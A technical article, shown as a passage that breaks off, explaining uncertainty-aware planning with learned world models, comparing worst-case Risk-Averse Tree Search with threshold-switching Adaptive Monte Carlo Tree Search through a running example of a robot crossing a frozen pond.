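# Uncertainty-aware planning with learned world models: when an agent should stop assuming the worst

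## Planning with a learned model and the two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty-aware planning methods choose actions using a predictive model while allowing for the model's errors. The agent has usually learned the model from its own past experience, so the predictions tend to be good where it has plenty of experience and poor where it has little. An agent with a poor model can prepare for the worst outcome the model allows, or it can trust the model's ordinary predictions and pursue reward. Since 2019, researchers have built agents that start with the first approach and move to the second as they become less uncertain about the model.

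A robot has to cross a frozen pond without knowing how slippery the ice is. A short path runs beside a hole in the ice, and a long path stays well clear of it. Reaching the far side by the short path is worth 10, and sliding into the hole is worth −20. The long path uses more time and battery but is always worth 6. If the robot slides into the hole on a fraction p of short crossings, the short path is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p on average, which is better than the long path when p is below about 0.13.

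In ten practice crossings on similar ice, away from the hole, the robot slipped once. Its best estimate of p is therefore 0.1, which makes the short path worth 7, compared with 6 for the alternative. But ten crossings are little evidence. If the true slip rate were 0.3, the robot would still slip at most once in ten crossings about 15% of the time, and the short path would be worth only 1.

### The decision problem and the learned model

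The standard mathematical form of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, builds it from a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move between states, a starting distribution and a table of transition probabilities. The entry P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix these chances; how the agent arrived there makes no difference. A rule for choosing actions is a policy, and its return is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

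R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, P the transition table, and γ a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1.

The value V(s) of a state is the best return an agent can get from it. Values obey the Bellman equation, which Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, uses as the starting point for the ordinary, risk-indifferent kind of planning:

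V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. The best action has the largest total of immediate reward and average value of the next state. On the pond, ignoring the discount, this means comparing 7 with 6.

In most practical tasks the true table P is unavailable, so the agent has to use a learned model, or world model, instead. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) defines this model as a conditional distribution over the next state and reward, given the present state and action, with parameters fitted to a limited amount of interaction. This is the narrow sense of "world model", as *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out. Other branches of AI also use the term for general-purpose simulators. Feeding the model's predictions back into it produces a rollout, an imagined sequence of states and rewards.

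A planner that uses a learned model compares many courses of action and keeps the one with the highest predicted return, so it tends to pick actions whose returns the model overestimates. Rigter describes this as model exploitation, in which the policy comes to depend on errors in the model. If the model's predictions for twenty routes across the pond are wrong, some too high and some too low, the planner will probably favour one of the overestimated routes, even if the errors average zero.

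### Planning by tree search

Many problems have too many states for a planner to solve the Bellman equation in all of them. A tree search instead works forward from the present state only. The agent chooses an action at each decision node. Each action leads to a chance node, where the environment determines the next state, which becomes a new decision node. The value of a decision node is the maximum over its actions. *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2023) describes the classical expectiminimax algorithm, in which the value of a chance node is the average of its children's values, weighted by their probabilities.

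Even this tree soon grows too large, so Monte Carlo tree search explores it by sampling. *Quantum-enhanced Monte Carlo Tree Search framework for combinatorial optimization problems* (2026) divides each iteration into four phases. The search first selects a path down the existing tree to a node with an untried action. It then expands the tree by adding a child for that action, and simulates the rest of the run from there with a simple or random policy. Finally, it passes the resulting return back up the path, updating each node's visit count and value estimate.

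The selection phase needs a rule for dividing effort between actions that look good and actions that the search has hardly tried. The usual one is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006. The search picks the action with the highest score:

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the current value estimate, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives an example with c = 1. Two moves have been tried once each. The first won and scores 1.83, and the second lost and scores 0.83, so the search tries the first again. If the first move has won six of its ten trials when the second has still had only one, the first scores 0.6 + 0.49 = 1.09 and the second scores 0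 + 1.55 = 1.55, so the search returns to the second.

UCT's exploration takes place inside the model and determines how computing time is allocated. The real robot is unharmed if the simulated one falls into the hole, and the exploration adds no information about the real ice.

The short path is a single action with two outcomes, worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. An ordinary search samples nominal transitions, which are next states drawn from the model's best-estimate probabilities, and its value for the action converges to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. If the search takes the minimum at the chance node instead of the average, it uses a worst-case transition, the reachable next state with the lowest value, and the action is worth −20. The first planner takes the short path and the second takes the long one, although they have the same model and rewards and their searches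 differ only in this operation.

In *Act as You Learn*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) implement the minimum as a probability vector with a 1 for the lowest-valued reachable state and 0 for all others. Their full algorithm switches between nominal and worst-case transitions. They describe the less cautious mode as "more risk-seeking", which is a little misleading because a planner that takes averages is risk-neutral. "Reward-seeking" is a better term for planning on nominal transitions, and "pessimistic" for planning on worst-case ones.

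Taking the minimum is a pessimistic way to plan, and it becomes more so as the search gets deeper. A search that looks five steps ahead and takes the minimum at every chance node is preparing for five bad outcomes in a row. If each has probability 0.1, the sequence has a probability of one in 100,000 under the model. The minimum also depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how probable they are, so the short path is worth −20 whether the slip rate is 0.3 or 0.001. More crossings will not change that value unless the model rules out slipping altogether. The planner therefore needs a separate reason to stop using the minimum, and the usual candidate is a measure of how much it still has to learn.

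### What more data can and cannot remove

Rigter distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and further observation reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and remains even when the agent knows the transition probabilities exactly. In the pond example, the robot's uncertainty about p is epistemic. Once it knows p, its remaining uncertainty about whether it will slip on the next crossing is aleatoric. Ten thousand crossings would give the robot a very precise estimate of p but would not change how often it slips.

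To tell the two apart in practice, researchers often train an ensemble: several copies of the model that start from different random parameters and, in some designs, learn from different resamplings of the data. Each copy predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. Where data are plentiful the copies should converge on similar means, and where data are scarce they are free to differ. The law of total variance then splits the ensemble's overall uncertainty in two:

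total variance = variance of the members' means + mean of the members' variances

The first term, ensemble disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty. The second, the average randomness that the members predict in the environment, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose four models predict how many centimetres the robot will slide after one step on each of two patches of ice, one it has barely visited and one it has visited often.

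| | New patch: mean | New patch: variance | Familiar patch: mean | Familiar patch: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Model 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 11 |

The average prediction is 5 cm on both patches. On the new patch, the means differ from 5 by −3, −1, −1 and 5, so their variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 9. The mean of the variances is 2, which brings the total to 11. On the familiar patch, the variance of the means is 0.5 and the mean of the variances is 10.5, so the total is also 11. The robot has good reason to gather more data on the new patch but little reason to do so on the familiar one, where the models' means are already similar and most of the variance comes from the erratic ice.

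Whether an agent needs to separate the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how it uses the estimate. Aghabozorgi and colleagues use the combined standard deviation σ to give each imagined transition a training weight of 1/(σ + 1). The total is enough for this purpose because either kind of uncertainty makes a training example noisy. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) merges the ensemble into a single bell curve with the same mean and total variance, so the planner doesn't have to sample individual members. A planner with only the merged curve could not distinguish the two patches of ice. An agent that is meant to become less cautious as it learns has to track the two kinds separately, or it may stay cautious on the familiar patch while waiting for a drop in uncertainty that will never come.

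Instead of an ensemble, an agent can maintain a belief, a probability distribution over candidate models that it updates with Bayes' rule as data arrive. Luo and colleagues use a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. They draw several sets of weights from it and use them much like ensemble members.

However, disagreement is only a proxy for ignorance. *Biased Dreams* (2026) states that agreement among the members indicates a reliable model, provided that the models have enough capacity to represent the environment. Four models that are too simple to represent a thin spot in the ice can agree closely and all be wrong. Rigter also reports that uncertainty estimates from neural network models are often unreliable in practice. This is a serious weakness for an agent that uses disagreement to decide when to stop being careful, because a falsely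 low reading removes the caution just where the robot needs it.

### Ambiguity sets and conditional value at risk

Pessimism can also apply to models instead of outcomes. An ambiguity set is the collection of transition tables that the planner treats as possible, and robust planning looks for the policy with the best expected return under the least favourable of them:

max over π of min over P in the set of R(π, P)

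Grand-Clément's basic example of such a set contains every table whose entries lie within some distance ε of the observed frequencies, where ε depends on the number of observations. Suppose the robot's best estimate of the slip rate is 0.1, but it regards rates from 0.02 to 0.3 as possible. The robust value of the short path is 10 − 30 × 0.3 = 1, so the robot takes the long path. After a thousand practice crossings with a hundred slips, its best estimate is still 0.1, but a reasonable range might be 0.08 to 0.12. The robust value is then 10 − 30 × 0.12 = 6.4, so the robot takes the short path.

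Unlike a minimum over outcomes, a minimum over models becomes less pessimistic as data accumulate, because the robust planner still averages over outcomes within each model. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes this kind of planner as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse". The minimum over next states is the extreme case in which the set of models contains every possible distribution over the reachable states.

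Robust planning is tractable only for ambiguity sets with a suitable structure. The most common assumption is rectangularity, which lets the worst transition probabilities for each state and action vary independently of all the others. The Bellman equation then needs only one extra minimum:

V(s) = maxₐ min over P(· | s, a) in the set of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

For general sets, Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large cases. Rectangular sets are more convenient, but Rigter points out that they make planning more conservative because every transition can take its worst value at the same time. Suppose slippery ice is dangerous beside the hole but helps the robot down a slope further on. A rectangular planner assumes slippery ice at the hole and rough ice on the slope, even if the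 robot knows that the whole pond is equally slippery.

A third measure of caution looks at the bad tail of the outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level λ is the average outcome in the worst fraction λ of cases. Grand-Clément also gives it in an equivalent form:

CVaR_λ(X) = min E_Q[X], over all distributions Q with Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/λ for every outcome ω

For the short path with p = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the worst fifth of cases is half slips and half safe crossings, so the CVaR is (−20 + 10)/2 = −5. At λ = 1 the CVaR equals the ordinary average of 7, and at λ = 0.1 or below it equals the minimum of −20. The second form of the definition shows that CVaR is a worst case over the set of distributions in which no outcome is more than 1/λ times as likely as it was originally.

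A planner can apply CVaR once to the whole run or again at every step, and the results can differ. Rigter gives an example with two random steps and four equally likely final costs, of which the two highest are 2 and 4. At the 50% level, the CVaR of the whole run is the average of those two, 3. Applying CVaR at each step counts only the bad branch both times, which gives 4. The caution compounds across steps, as it does when taking minimums in a deep search tree.

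Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the transition table as random and score a policy by some measure of how its return varies across tables. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions on that measure, the step-by-step recursion of the Bellman equation works for only three objectives: the worst table, the best table and the average. An agent that used CVaR to move gradually from pessimism to risk neutrality as it learned would therefore need a more complex method, such as attaching extra information to each state. An agent that plans for the worst at first and for the average later can keep a simple recursion in each phase, but it also needs a threshold for the level of uncertainty at which it switches, which the theorem doesn't specify.

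### Caution, exploration and exploitation

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has long dealt with the tension between exploring to gather data and exploiting what the agent already knows to earn reward. Caution, a third aim, limits losses but conflicts with both.

Suppose the robot has no other ice to practise on. If it allows for slip rates up to 0.3, it takes the long path, where it learns nothing about the ice beside the hole. Its ambiguity set doesn't narrow, so it takes the long path again. If the true slip rate is 0.05, the short path is worth 8.5, and the robot gives up 2.5 on every crossing for as long as it operates. A few crossings by the short path would narrow the range. But if the true rate is 0.3, each of them earns 5 less on average than the long path, and a robot that falls into the hole and cannot climb out also loses every later crossing.

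A planner can use the same estimate of epistemic uncertainty either to avoid risk or to explore. A pessimistic planner stays away from regions where the estimate is high. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) instead carries the learned model's uncertainty through the search tree and uses it to guide exploration. On variations of Deep Sea, a benchmark designed to make exploration hard, its agent found solutions much faster than an otherwise equivalent agent that did not use the search to estimate uncertainty.

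Learning can improve an agent's worst-case return. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent does not know which is which. If it must ignore its history, the highest worst-case return it can get is about 2.4 (with γ = 0.9), by tossing a coin every time. If it tosses the coin once, observes the result and then always takes the good action, its worst-case return is about 4.3. Learning is easy in this example because a single trial removes all the uncertainty and a wrong guess forfeits only one reward. It is harder beside the hole, where one crossing gives little information about p and a slip incurs a penalty of 20.

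## Planning always for the worst case: Risk-Averse Tree Search

So far, the ice on the pond has stayed the same between crossings. If it is thawing, even a perfect estimate of today's slip rate will soon be out of date. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) presents a planner for this situation called Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS). RATS has an exact model of how the environment behaves now but not of how that behaviour will change, so it plans for the most damaging change possible. It is as cautious on its thousandth step as on its first, which makes it a good baseline for agents that become less cautious as they learn.

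### Drift at a bounded rate

A non-stationary MDP has a separate transition table p_t(s′ | s, a) for each time step t, and its rewards r_t can change too. Adding time to the state turns it into an ordinary MDP, which works well if the agent can replay the task from the beginning. An agent that goes through the task only once can't revisit an earlier time or sample a later one, so it has no data from the tables it will need next.

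If the tables could change arbitrarily from one step to the next, knowing the present one would be of little use. Lecarpentier and Rachelson therefore assume that they are Lipschitz continuous in time, which means that there is a limit on how fast they can change. For any two times t and t̂, and for all states and actions:

W₁( p_t(· | s, a), p_t̂(· | s, a) ) ≤ L_p |t − t̂|

| r_t(s, a, s′) − r_t̂(s, a, s′) | ≤ L_r |t − t̂|

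L_p and L_r are constants, and the planner needs to know them or at least have pessimistic estimates of them.

W₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. If each distribution is a heap of sand spread over the states, W₁ is the least work, measured as mass times distance, that turns one heap into the other:

W₁(μ, ν) = min E[ d(x, y) ], over all joint distributions of x and y in which x follows μ and y follows ν

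Here d is the distance between two states. In his thesis, *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, Lecarpentier (2020) explains the choice of the Wasserstein distance by comparing three distributions over where a rocket lands, one in the moon's northern hemisphere, one in its southern hemisphere, and one on Jupiter. Total variation, a common measure that compares probabilities without regard to distance, treats the three as equally far apart because none of them overlap. The Wasserstein distance puts the two lunar distributions close together and the Jupiter one far from both.

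Suppose the far bank of the pond is 4 metres from the hole. If the slip rate rises from 0.1 to 0.15, 0.05 of the probability moves 4 metres, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2. With L_p = 0.2, the slip rate can change by at most 0.05 per time step.

### What the adversary may do at each depth

At each real time step t₀, RATS receives a snapshot of the true transition table and rewards at that moment. Lecarpentier argues that this is often realistic. For example, a glider can work out where the updrafts are now from the position of the clouds, but predicting where they will be later is much harder.

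The search then treats the environment as an opponent that picks the future tables. For an action at a later time t, the opponent can pick any table within a Wasserstein distance of L_p |t − t₀| from the snapshot. This limit is zero for the agent's next action, so the opponent can't change the table used there, and it grows by L_p with each further level of the tree.

If the robot can start the short crossing immediately, the slip rate is 0.1 and the short path has a value of 7, compared with 6 for the long one. If the robot must first walk for one time step to reach the ice, the adversary can raise the slip rate to 0.15. The short path's value is then 10 − 30 × 0.15 = 5.5, so the robot takes the long one. If the ice is two steps away, the short path's value is 4. If it is eighteen steps away, the adversary can make a slip certain, and the value is −20, the same as taking the minimum over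 outcomes. RATS therefore shifts from averaging over outcomes to taking the minimum as it plans further ahead, regardless of how much experience the robot has.

The Lipschitz condition requires each table to be close to the one before it, so the adversary's best choice at one step depends on its choices at the others. This makes the problem hard to solve, so Lecarpentier and Rachelson relax it, requiring only that each table be close enough to the snapshot. On the pond, the adversary could then use a slip rate of 0.15 one step ahead and 0 two steps ahead, a change three times as fast as the limit allows.

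The relaxation makes the ambiguity set rectangular, so a Bellman equation holds and the search can work upwards from the bottom of the tree. It also gives the adversary more freedom, which tends to make the planner more pessimistic. Lecarpentier doesn't quantify the difference and expects any general bound on it to be too loose to be useful.

### The minimax search

RATS first builds the complete tree down to a chosen depth d_max, expanding every action and every reachable next state instead of sampling as Monte Carlo tree search does. It then assigns values to the leaves, using the known value where the run has ended and a heuristic estimate for the other leaves.

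Values then pass up the tree. At each chance node, the adversary chooses the admissible table and reward that minimise

R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where R is the expected immediate reward. At each decision node, the agent takes the maximum over its actions. When the values reach the root, the agent carries out the best action in the real environment, receives a new snapshot, and starts again with a new tree.

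Lecarpentier and Rachelson give a formula for the adversary's choice. It reduces the expected reward by (L_p + L_r)|t − t₀| and mixes the snapshot with a distribution p_sat, which puts all the probability on the lowest-valued next state:

p̂ = (1 − λ) p_t₀ + λ p_sat, with λ = min( 1, L_p |t − t₀| / W₁(p_sat, p_t₀) )

For a crossing one step ahead on the pond, W₁(p_sat, p_t₀) is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so λ is 0.2/3.6, or about 0.056. The slip rate is 0.15, as before.

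They present this as an exact solution, but it can miss the true minimum when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose the robot is currently certain to reach the bank, worth 10. A patch of slush, worth 0, is 1 metre from the bank, and the hole, worth −20, is 4 metres from it. With an allowance of 0.2, the formula moves a probability of 0.05 to the hole, which lowers the value to 8.5. Moving a probability of 0.2 to the slush would use the same allowance and lower the value to 8. The formula always moves probability towards the worst state, even when moving it to a nearer one would lower the value more for the same allowance. In such cases, RATS is less cautious than its definition implies.

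The heuristic matters less as the tree gets deeper. If it is wrong by at most δ at the leaves, the error at the root is at most γ^d_max δ. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a heuristic that is always zero, δ can be as large as 10, and the tree needs 44 levels to guarantee an error below 0.1 at the root.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson also suggest a more informative heuristic. It estimates the leaf's value under the present snapshot, using some fixed policy, and subtracts the most that drift could have reduced that value by then, (L_p + L_r)|t − t₀|/(1 − γ). This only helps if drift is slow. With L_p = 1 and no drift in the rewards, the deduction six steps ahead is 60, although no value can be lower than −10. A reviewer in the reports published by NeurIPS (2019) similarly said of the whole method that the constant has to be quite small, or the set of admissible models hardly excludes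 anything.

### The non-stationary bridge

The test environment is a small grid with a goal at each end. The agent starts between them and earns 1 for reaching either, but the right-hand goal is closer, so it is worth more after discounting at γ = 0.9. There are holes along the way, and falling into one ends the run with a reward of −1. At time 0 every move succeeds. As time passes, an attempt to move left or right becomes more likely to take the agent up or down instead, until the agent moves as intended with probability 0.55 and moves up or down with probability 0.225 each.

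A parameter ε sets how the slipperiness is divided between the two bridges. At ε = 0 only the left bridge becomes slippery, at ε = 1 only the right one does, and values in between split it proportionally.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson compared RATS with two planners that use dynamic programming to maximise the expected return. DP-snapshot treats the current snapshot as permanent and plans again at every step. DP-NSMDP is given the bridge's future changes in advance, and they describe it as an upper bound on performance. RATS searched to depth 6 with L_p = 1. At this depth, every leaf of its search tree is the end of a run, so RATS needed no heuristic.

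RATS always begins by moving left, because the shorter way to the right would be dangerous if the bridge became slippery. DP-snapshot always begins by moving right, since its first snapshot contains no slipping at all. Lecarpentier and Rachelson report the average return and the CVaR at 5%, the average over the worst twentieth of runs:

| Side that becomes slippery | Measure | RATS | DP-snapshot | DP-NSMDP |
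|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only (ε = 0) | Average | −0.026 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| | CVaR | −0.81 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Both (ε = 0.5) | Average | −0.032 | −0.46 | −0.077 |
| | CVaR | −0.81 | −0.90 | −0.81 |
| Right only (ε = 1) | Average | 0.67 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| | CVaR | 0.095 | −0.90 | −0.033 |

Because it is cautious, RATS averages about 0.5 less than DP-snapshot when the left side becomes slippery, but about 1.45 more when the right side does. Its average also varies less, from −0.03 to 0.67, while DP-snapshot's ranges from −0.78 to 0.48. This fits RATS's aim of raising its lowest possible return.

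RATS has the best CVaR, or ties for it, in every case, but it clearly does better in the tail only at ε = 1. A fall is worth −0.90 after one step of discounting and −0.81 after two, so the figures for ε = 0 and ε = 0.5 are what one would see if both RATS and DP-snapshot fell into a hole in all of their worst runs, with RATS falling one step later.

The samples are also small. The appendix lists 96 episodes of at most ten steps, so the worst 5% is no more than about five episodes. RATS has a slightly higher average than DP-NSMDP in two of the three cases, which should be impossible with enough runs. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore probably noise.

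The test leaves out other planners designed for changing or uncertain environments. One NeurIPS reviewer was disappointed by this and by the lack of experiments with the heuristics. Another wanted the relaxed problem compared with a brute-force solution of the original one on a small example. The bridge results are fairly convincing evidence that RATS behaves differently from a planner that ignores drift, but they give little evidence about whether RATS is better than other robust methods.

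### Computational cost

For B real time steps, with |S| states and |A| actions, the total cost of RATS is of order

B |S|^1.5 |A| (|S| |A|)^d_max

The last factor dominates because, in the worst case, every action can lead to every state, so each new level multiplies the size of the tree by |S| |A|. The factor |S|^1.5 comes from the chance nodes, where computing a Wasserstein distance requires solving a linear programme.

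The bridge is much easier than this worst case because each move has only a few possible results. Lecarpentier and Rachelson ran the experiment on a laptop and give an upper bound of 89,579,520 computed transitions. This equals 30 × 12⁶, which fits four actions with three outcomes each, six levels of search, and ten steps for each of the three planners. On that reading, one decision requires computing about 3 million transitions. Searching ten levels deep instead of six would require about 62 billion, even on this small grid. They acknowledge that RATS is computationally intensive and leave larger problems to future work.

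### The correct snapshot and the fixed caution

Luo and colleagues object that this approach assumes the agent knows the present dynamics, and that its pessimism doesn't change with what the agent learns. Their example is a city that dispatches emergency vehicles. When traffic conditions suddenly change, the dispatchers may know that something is different without knowing what, and they have to keep sending vehicles while they find out.

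An incorrect snapshot is particularly harmful to RATS because the method protects the agent against future drift but not against errors in its model of the present. Suppose a sudden thaw has raised the slip rate to 0.3 but the robot's snapshot still has it at 0.1. The adversary has no allowance at the first step, so RATS values an immediate crossing at 7 when it is really worth 1. The set of admissible tables includes the true rate only for crossings at least four steps ahead. A learned model is likely to have errors of this kind, especially just after a change.

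The second objection is that the allowance L_p |t − t₀| doesn't depend on data. Suppose the thaw stops and the slip rate stays at 0.1 for a thousand steps. Every new snapshot shows the same rate, but the adversary's allowance is as large around each new snapshot as it was around the first. A robot that has to walk one step to reach the ice still values the short path at 5.5, takes the long one, and gives up 1 on every crossing. An ambiguity set built from observed frequencies would have narrowed by then.

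A thousand steps without change are at least some evidence that L_p = 0.2 is too high for this pond, but RATS has no way of using that evidence. Its caution is still partly justified, because if the environment can start to drift at any time, those steps do not rule out a thaw on the next one, and old data become outdated anyway. Lecarpentier accepts that the policy can be too conservative. In experiments he left out of the thesis, it could perform poorly when the environment did not evolve adversarially. He suggests keeping the admissible models close to a fixed reference model, or learning which states and actions change adversarially, as Lim, Xu and Mannor had proposed in 2013 for robust MDPs.

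Luo and colleagues also change the problem, which gives their criticism some of its force. They assume that the environment changes abruptly at certain moments and stays fixed in between, whereas RATS assumes gradual and continuing drift. Between abrupt changes, observations remain valid and accumulate, so the agent's epistemic uncertainty falls, and it falls fastest in the places the agent visits most. An agent that keeps planning for the worst in those places gives up reward to guard against something it could already have ruled out.

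## Switching at a threshold: how Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search works

Luo and colleagues designed Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search (ADA-MCTS) for an environment that changes abruptly and then stays fixed. After a change, the agent plans by assuming worst-case transitions. As it gathers data, it switches to nominal transitions, starting with the states and actions it has learned well. Two thresholds control the switch, one for epistemic uncertainty and one for aleatoric uncertainty.

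### What the agent knows after a change

Suppose a sudden thaw alters the ice on the pond. Luo and colleagues assume that an anomaly detector, a program that looks for unusual data, signals that the dynamics have changed but not how. The robot still has the model it learned on the old ice, and it has to keep crossing while it gathers data on the new ice. They recommend that the robot also train a new policy offline, while ADA-MCTS makes the decisions that can't wait for that training.

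Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, a toolkit for testing agents in changing environments, sort earlier methods by what changes and how much the agent knows about the change. They class ADA-MCTS as a method that handles a single discrete change in the transitions without assuming a bound on its size. RATS needs both a bound and knowledge of the current dynamics. Although ADA-MCTS has no formal bound, Luo and colleagues expect adaptation to be pointless if the environment has changed drastically.

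The method depends heavily on the detector. If the detector misses the thaw, the robot keeps relying on its old model instead of starting a new one. A false alarm is less serious, because it only makes the robot too cautious for a while.

### Building the new model from the old one

Training a new model from scratch would take too long. A copy of the old model would be ready immediately, but it would keep the old low uncertainty estimates, which are out of date. Luo and colleagues avoid both problems with a method from *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, Konidaris and colleagues, 2017).

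Killian and colleagues give the example of a robot that has learned to swing several bats of different lengths and masses. It should learn to swing a new bat faster than it learned the first. Their Bayesian neural network takes as input the state, the action and the latent parameters w, a short list of numbers describing how this bat differs from the others. The network's weights store what all the bats have in common, so with a new bat the robot mainly has to find a suitable w. On the pond, w might represent how slippery the ice is.

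When the detector reports a change, ADA-MCTS copies the old model's weights into a new model and draws a fresh w from a prior distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. It also opens an empty data store for the new environment. The robot then chooses each action with a tree search that uses both models, and records every transition. After the first episode and every fifth episode after that, the algorithm tunes the new model if the store holds at least 50 transitions. Each tuning session makes two updates, and each update adjusts w and then the weights.

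The new model therefore stays the same throughout an episode, however much the robot observes. This suits a task with many short episodes. In a task that never ends, such as dispatching ambulances, someone would have to divide the work into episodes, or the agent would never learn from its new data.

The latent parameters w also affect the uncertainty estimates. Killian and colleagues trained one network on two versions of a navigation task, then gave it the w for one version. The variance of its predictions was three times as high in an area the agent had explored only in the other version as in areas it had explored in the version being tested. ADA-MCTS needs the estimates to work this way because old data about a patch of ice are little help in predicting how the same patch behaves after a thaw.

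However, that network had been trained on two versions of the task. A network trained in only one environment has had little chance to learn how to use w, so a fresh w may hardly change its output. The new model would then start with roughly the same uncertainty estimates as the old one.

### Two measures of uncertainty

To estimate uncertainty, ADA-MCTS draws N sets of weights from the network's weight distribution. For state s and action a, the i-th set predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the means:

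Var_E(s, a) = Σᵢ ( μᵢ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a) )² / (N − 1)

Here μ̄ is the average of the N means. The aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the predicted variances, taken over a whole set S′ of state–action pairs:

Var_A(S′) = (1/|S′|) Σ over (s, a) in S′ of [ (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ²(s, a) ]

These are close to the two terms of the law of total variance. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues applied that law to Bayesian neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) and tested the split on data with gaps and uneven noise. The epistemic term was high in the gaps, but the total uncertainty did not identify them. In a second test, the epistemic term was highest near a boundary where the dynamics were hard to learn, even though the data were scarcest elsewhere. The epistemic term therefore depends on more than how often the agent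 has visited a place.

The quality of the split depended on how they trained the network. With one setting, their approximate training method gave results similar to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method they treat as the gold standard, but with other settings it did not. A fixed threshold is also sensitive to training, because two networks trained differently on the same data could produce values on opposite sides of it.

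Luo and colleagues average the aleatoric term over many pairs because the agent may have few observations of any one pair, and averaging makes the estimate more stable. This gives a single number for the whole set, so the agent can't use it to tell an erratic patch of ice from a steady one.

### The sampling rule

Most of ADA-MCTS is ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with the UCT selection rule. The difference is in how it draws the next state. For each draw, it calculates how much each kind of uncertainty has risen from the old model to the new one:

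δ_E = Var_E(new model; s, a) − Var_E(old model; s, a)

δ_A = Var_A(new model; S′) − Var_A(old model; S′)

If δ_E ≤ ε_E and δ_A ≤ ε_A, the search draws a nominal transition from the new model. Otherwise it draws a worst-case transition from the old model. Luo and colleagues set the epistemic threshold ε_E to 0.02 and the aleatoric threshold ε_A to 0 in all their experiments.

Suppose five sets of weights predict how many metres the robot will travel in one step on the new ice. The old model's epistemic variance for this step was 0.002, and the aleatoric condition holds.

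| | Early | After more data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 0.70, 0.50, 0.90, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.72, 0.66, 0.74, 0.68, 0.70 |
| New model's variance | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Old model's variance | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Rise, δ_E | 0.023 | −0.001 |
| Next state drawn | Worst case, old model | Nominal, new model |

The early means differ from their average of 0.70 by 0, −0.2, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. The squares of these differences add up to 0.10, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.025. The rise of 0.023 is above the threshold, so the search stays pessimistic. After more data, the squares add up to 0.004, the variance is 0.001, and the search switches. The average prediction is 0.70 in both cases, so the robot changes its behaviour only because the five predictions now agree more closely.

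The early case is close to the threshold. If the formula divided by N instead of N − 1, the variance would be 0.020 and the rise 0.018, and the search would already have switched. If the means follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a variance estimated from five draws is about 70% of the true variance, so chance could easily decide a case like this one. More draws would reduce the error but take more computing time.

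The switch is also abrupt. When the new model's variance for crossing beside the hole is just above 0.022, the search treats a slip as certain and values the short path at −20. Just below 0.022, it averages over the outcomes and values the path at 7 if the slip rate is still 0.1. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* (2023) instead adjusts the search gradually, by reducing UCT's exploration bonus as the model's estimated uncertainty grows.

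The search checks the epistemic condition separately for each state and action, so one simulated run can contain both nominal and worst-case transitions. The robot might use nominal transitions across the open ice, where it has plenty of data, and worst-case transitions beside the hole. This avoids much of the pessimism of a search that takes the minimum at every step, because it assumes the worst only at unfamiliar steps.

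ADA-MCTS uses the same rule in the simulation phase, beyond the edge of the tree. To pick a worst-case transition there, it must identify the successor with the lowest value, but the tree has no value estimates for those states yet. The pseudocode doesn't specify where they should come from. An implementation could use a heuristic, whose quality would affect how pessimistic the search is.

### A worst case with no limit on its probability

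In Lecarpentier and Rachelson's formula for RATS, the bound on drift limits how much probability the adversary can move to the lowest-valued successor. In its pessimistic mode, ADA-MCTS moves all the probability to that successor from the first step onwards.

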